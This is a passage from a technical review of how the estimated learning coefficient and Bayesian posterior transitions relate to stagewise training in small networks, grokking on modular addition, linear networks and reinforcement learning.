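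Tuning can't solve the problem at a saddle. The estimate for the single linear neuron at the origin was −⅓ when γ was twice nβ. Each dormant neuron that matches the same unlearned feature contributes −⅓, so 30 of them give −10. Once a neuron has learned the feature, the residual is zero and these negative contributions disappear. The estimate therefore jumps up when the loss drops, even if the new solution is hardly more complex. A rising estimate is weak evidence of growing complexity when the earlier plateau is a saddle.

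Researchers nevertheless use the estimator throughout training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), for example, defines the coefficient at a local minimum but tracks its estimate over training checkpoints, citing earlier work that did the same.

### Training runs with opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues trained the six-input network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples. In the first set of runs, the weights started in a square with a little noise added, so that the network would pass near critical points with high loss. A second set of 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100.

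The loss levelled off at values that match the known critical points. Each time it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated learning coefficient rose. Chen and colleagues call this pattern opposing staircases. The longest sequence they observed had four solutions:

1. a square with two positive biases and one corner whose output is switched off by a large negative bias;
2. a square with one positive bias;
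3. a pentagon;
4. a pentagon with one positive bias.

Transitions were uncommon in the first set. Seven of 30 random seeds had one, according to an appendix that shows those runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative estimates at some squares with switched-off outputs to using the same step size at every checkpoint, and say that adjusting the step size can correct the problem.

Unlike in the AGF setting, the weights in these runs were of ordinary size from the start. In the first set, a square already represents up to four inputs, so the runs don't show the order in which a network starting near zero would learn its first vectors.

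The plateaus also differ. At the pentagon, the unused sixth output has a negative bias and never fires, so small changes to it leave the loss unchanged. The pentagon therefore seems to be a flat local minimum rather than a saddle. This makes its learning coefficient well defined, but also means that training leaves it by a different mechanism than a dormant neuron's exponential growth.

No run reached the hexagon, although the posterior favors it at 1,000 samples. Chen and colleagues' formula for the loss suggests why. At the pentagon with a positive bias, giving the sixth input a vector of small length ℓ raises the loss by about 0.09ℓ² if the other weights stay fixed. This solution is then also a local minimum, and training would need noise to leave it.

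### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed that training transitions have Bayesian antecedents, meaning that if training moves from solution A to solution B, there should be a sample size at which the posterior also shifts from concentrating near A to concentrating near B. They did not claim the converse, and it fails in their runs, where the posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon but training does not.

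Without the constant terms, a drop in loss together with a rise in λ is almost always enough for such a switch. The main requirement is therefore that λ rises at each transition, and the estimated λ rose at every observed transition. With the constants included, the switch from the square with one positive bias to the pentagon comes at about 380 samples. The analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between squares with several switched-off outputs, because their predicted switches come at such small sample sizes that slight errors in λ or the constants could remove them.

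The hypothesis compares only two solutions at a time, so a third may be more probable than both. For example, the formula gives a switch from the pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias at about 1,600 samples. By then the posterior has long favoured the hexagon, which the formula makes more than 100 million times as probable as either pentagon. Training can therefore end at a solution that the posterior never favours overall, even though every transition has a Bayesian counterpart.

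The hypothesis can also hold when the transitions occur in one order during training and in another as the sample size grows. In the earlier example with a wide and a narrow input, gradient flow learns the wide input first, although the narrow one has the smaller critical sample size. Each transition in training still has a counterpart in the posterior.

Chen and colleagues derived a condition for detecting such reversals. If the order in time matches the order in sample size, and the constants have no effect, the loss drop per unit of added λ must shrink from one transition to the next. In their longest sequence, this ratio falls from 0.018 for the step to the pentagon to 0.005 for the next step. In the two-input example, it rises from 0.04 to 0.0625.

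Some transitions in gradient flow may have no counterpart in the posterior. When one coefficient replaces the other in Pesme and Flammarion's example, the loss falls but λ stays the same. The posterior therefore puts more mass near the later solution at every sample size, unless the constant terms produce a switch.

Posterior samples at a given n show which solution has the most probability, and a loss curve shows which solutions the network visited. Even if the most probable solutions as n grows matched the visited ones perfectly, this wouldn't explain the order in which gradient descent visited them, because its path depends on local slopes and starting weights that the posterior does not contain. A more informative experiment would change something that affects only the activation order, such as the scale of an input or one feature's starting weights. The two-input network has only four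 weights, so sampling its posterior should be easy.

### Modular addition and linear networks

Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer quadratic network on modular addition with p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The network showed grokking. The estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved, although the estimate used only training data.

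In the autoencoder, by contrast, the estimate rises as the loss falls. The free energy formula allows both patterns because the training loss hardly changes late in grokking but drops at each transition in the autoencoder. Neither pattern determines the order of the Fourier features. Cullen and colleagues used one-hot inputs, for which AGF predicts no fixed order.

They interpret the fall as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one. The evidence for this ranking is the measured curve, since their closed-form values don't support it. For this network, the formula for the memorizing solution gives between about 2,800 and 27,100, far below the reference value of 80,900 for the general solution. These numbers aren't comparable, though, because the memorizing formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. In further runs, the final estimate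 grew linearly with both p and the number of neurons, as the formula for the general solution predicts. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had already found the linear growth with p in 2023.

Lakkapragada trained linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs to convergence at 20 fixed ranks and measured the coefficient at the end of each run. The exact value at rank r is 100r − 0.5r². His fitted curve had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², which have the right form but are about 13% too small. There seem to be no published estimates that follow a linear network from plateau to plateau, although the exact values for its submodels would make this a good test of the estimator.

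### Work since 2023

Lakkapragada also tested the stronger idea that the change in free energy between two solutions determines how long a network takes to move from one to the other. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 eventually generalized. Their waiting times had the predicted relation to the change in free energy, but the fit was poor. In 60 runs of the superposition model, the direction of the relation depended on how he detected transitions, and he called the result inconclusive. AGF gives a reason to doubt the idea when the initial weights are small, because the waiting time then depends on the initialization scale and the utility, and the free energy contains neither.

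*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible one, replaces the loss. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell and the estimated learning coefficient rose, which repeats the opposing staircases. Elliott and colleagues still describe the link between Bayesian transitions and stagewise training as a conjecture.

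Other recent work studies either the posterior or training, but not both. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives which attention pattern a posterior favours as the training set grows, and finds that the favoured pattern switches suddenly to one that copies earlier parts of the input. By design, the theory does not cover whether an optimizer would reach that pattern.

Under some conditions, the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes training resemble sampling from a posterior, so it could link the two. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, for weights that start aligned with the modes. When the labels are noisy, the long-run distribution of each mode is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, which has the same exponential form as a posterior. Without label noise, the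 long-run distribution is the same as under gradient flow. In their analysis, SGD noise doesn't fundamentally alter the saddle-to-saddle dynamics, so gradient flow still determines the order of the steps even where training ends in something like a posterior.
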